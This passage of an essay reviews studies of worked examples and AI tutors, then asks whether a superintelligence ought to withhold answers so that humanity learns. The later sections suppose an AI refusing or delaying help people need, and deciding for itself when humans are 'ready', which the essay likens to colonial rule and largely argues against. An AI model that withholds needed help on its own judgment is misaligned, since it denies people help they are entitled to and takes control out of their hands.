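The Australian psychologist John Sweller had reason to expect the opposite. He found in 1988 that problem solving can interfere with learning, according to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI and university mathematics. Novices who search for a solution use up working memory they need to grasp the general method. Sweller proposed giving them worked examples, which are problems with full solutions to study. A 2023 meta-analysis by Christina Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples raised mathematics results by 0.48 standard deviations, usually in comparison with solving problems alone.

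The results conflict less than they seem to, because productive failure ends with the teacher explaining the method. Neither group of researchers recommends withholding the answer for good. *Ascertaining Learning* concludes that the two traditions do disagree, but that both require learners to do the mental work that produces understanding. A pupil can do that work while studying someone else's solution, though copying one lets her avoid it.

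So if the visitor cared only about what people learned, this research wouldn't be a reason for it to stay away. It might wait until people had tried for a few years to design a power station, and then show them a good one. The gift would be almost as large as the original, and people would suffer far less than they would in four hundred years of hunger.

### AI tutors, with and without the answers

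AI tutors allow an almost literal test of the homework argument. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). In each of four ninety-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, then pupils practised on their own and took an exam without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others had a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rest had a tutor, also built on GPT-4, that had the correct solution, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints and not the answer.

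The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimated effects, which imply these scores out of 100:

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| **Books and notes only** | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| **Ordinary chat program** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| **Tutor that gave hints** | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the ordinary chat program did 48 per cent better in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam than pupils with books. Pupils with the hinting tutor did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam. Those with the chat program didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. People's satisfaction with the help they receive is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't harmed them.

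The most common message to the chat program was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but pupils didn't do reliably worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it most often reasoned wrongly, which suggests its mistakes didn't mislead them much. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem and might tempt pupils to rely on it more.

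*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) begins with a version of the homework argument, in which a mentor notices that a student has learned only to rely on her. In the first experiment, some adults worked through twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 and others without it, and then everyone did three more without help. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57 per cent of the last three, against 74 per cent for the others, and skipped more of them. But the researchers exaggerated the gap by excluding people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, because weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it.

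In a second experiment with 585 people, a test before the AI appeared replaced that rule. The gap shrank, with people who had been given the AI solving 71 per cent and those who had not solving 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was too small to be reliable. Most people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked it for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had it. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the less motivated may have chosen to copy. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and some people may just have been annoyed to lose the help.

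Several newer results are better for AI. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial with British pupils preparing for science exams at about sixteen. Those who revised with an AI tutor scored 13.95 marks, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. However, 31 per cent of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them were in the comparison group than in the AI group. Physics students at Harvard scored 4.4 after a lesson with an AI tutor designed for their course and 3.6 after a lecture with active exercises, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned reliably more than the group without help, but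 the difference between the two hint groups wasn't reliable.

In a trial in Taipei, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all the high school students learned to program with the same chatbot. For one group, an algorithm also chose which problem each student should try next. All the students took the final exam in person without devices. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports a gain in its title for what seems to be the same trial. If that is right, the algorithm helped by choosing problems and leaving students to solve them.

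Outside these trials, people choose their own kind of help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, as FutureEd points out, and it inferred the effect of AI without assigning anyone to use it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI on a task harmed people's answers to questions about it. But those questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same task, so they don't show whether people had gained a lasting skill.

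The evidence supports only a narrow form of the claim about children. Giving learners the answer often leaves them less able to manage alone, but the right kind of help does no harm and sometimes teaches them more than they would learn without it. A good parent who follows this research will still give a lot of help.

### Skills that nobody needs and children who never grow up

The pupils in Turkey were worse off because they had to take an exam without the laptops. If they had kept the laptops for life, the lower score might have mattered little, just as few people suffer from being unable to shoe a horse. Parents withhold help so that their children will become competent adults, but that is no reason for a machine to withhold help with skills that humanity will never need again.

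Some skills will still matter, though. Help can disappear, as it did from many clinics in 2025, and people need to understand a machine's work well enough to notice when it is wrong. Bastani and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators advised pilots to rely less on autopilot, so that they could still fly when it failed. *Ascertaining Learning* makes a similar point about students who seem able to judge an AI's mathematics but do much worse without the AI, because they never learned the procedures. A society that wants to keep control of its machines has the same strong reason to practise. But that reason is about keeping control later, and it would justify training engineers, judges and voters on the second planet as much as on the first.

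The analogy also assumes that the child will grow up. A daughter usually catches up with her father in about twenty years, and then he stops setting the rules. Humanity might never catch up with a machine that keeps improving, so the lessons might never end. If the machine decided when we were ready, it would be in the position of colonial powers that promised independence once they judged their subjects fit for it, and had a motive to keep judging them unfit.

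Adults are also entitled to refuse lessons. Almost nobody would thank a colleague who knew where a missing file was and kept quiet to build their character. But adults do sometimes ask for this treatment. A woman learning Spanish may tell her husband not to translate for her, and his silence then respects her choice. Humanity could similarly ask a superintelligence to give only hints in mathematics, or to leave constitutions to citizens. Shiffrin's objection would then lose most of its force, at least for those who had agreed. Mathematicians who wanted the answers could ask for them privately, but a country has to share one constitution, so those who lost the vote would also have to work on it without the superintelligence's help.

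### Who pays for the lesson

The teacher already knows the answers to a child's homework, and no one else is harmed if the child gets them wrong. Most of humanity's unfinished work is more like Wald's cure for cancer, because people die while they wait for it. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so a ten-year wait for human researchers could mean up to a hundred million deaths. A pupil who struggles also gets the benefit, but here one group would suffer so that another could become more capable. John Hick could answer this objection to his own defence of struggle by appealing to life after death, which a machine can't provide.

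A decent father who leaves his daughter to work out her fractions will still take her to hospital when her appendix bursts. Followed consistently, the analogy leads to the same conclusion as the result machine did for the vaccine and the novel. A good superintelligence would provide at once what people urgently need, and would hold back mainly where delay hurts nobody and people want to do the work themselves. That standard would have allowed most of what the visitor did.

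The analogy can still give the final-value view some support when the skill doesn't matter. Suppose a boy builds a lopsided birdhouse, and his father knows the boy will never do carpentry again. While the boy sleeps, the father could replace it with a perfect version of what the boy was trying to make. The boy would be delighted and would never find out. Many parents would leave the lopsided one alone, and they can't be doing so because they fear for the boy's future competence. They might object only to the secrecy, so suppose instead that the father openly offers to build a better one and the boy shrugs and agrees. Some parents would still feel that something was lost, although they might only be sorry that he gave up so easily. If they would feel the same about a boy who had worked hard and was simply tired, they are probably sorry that the birdhouse is no longer his own work.
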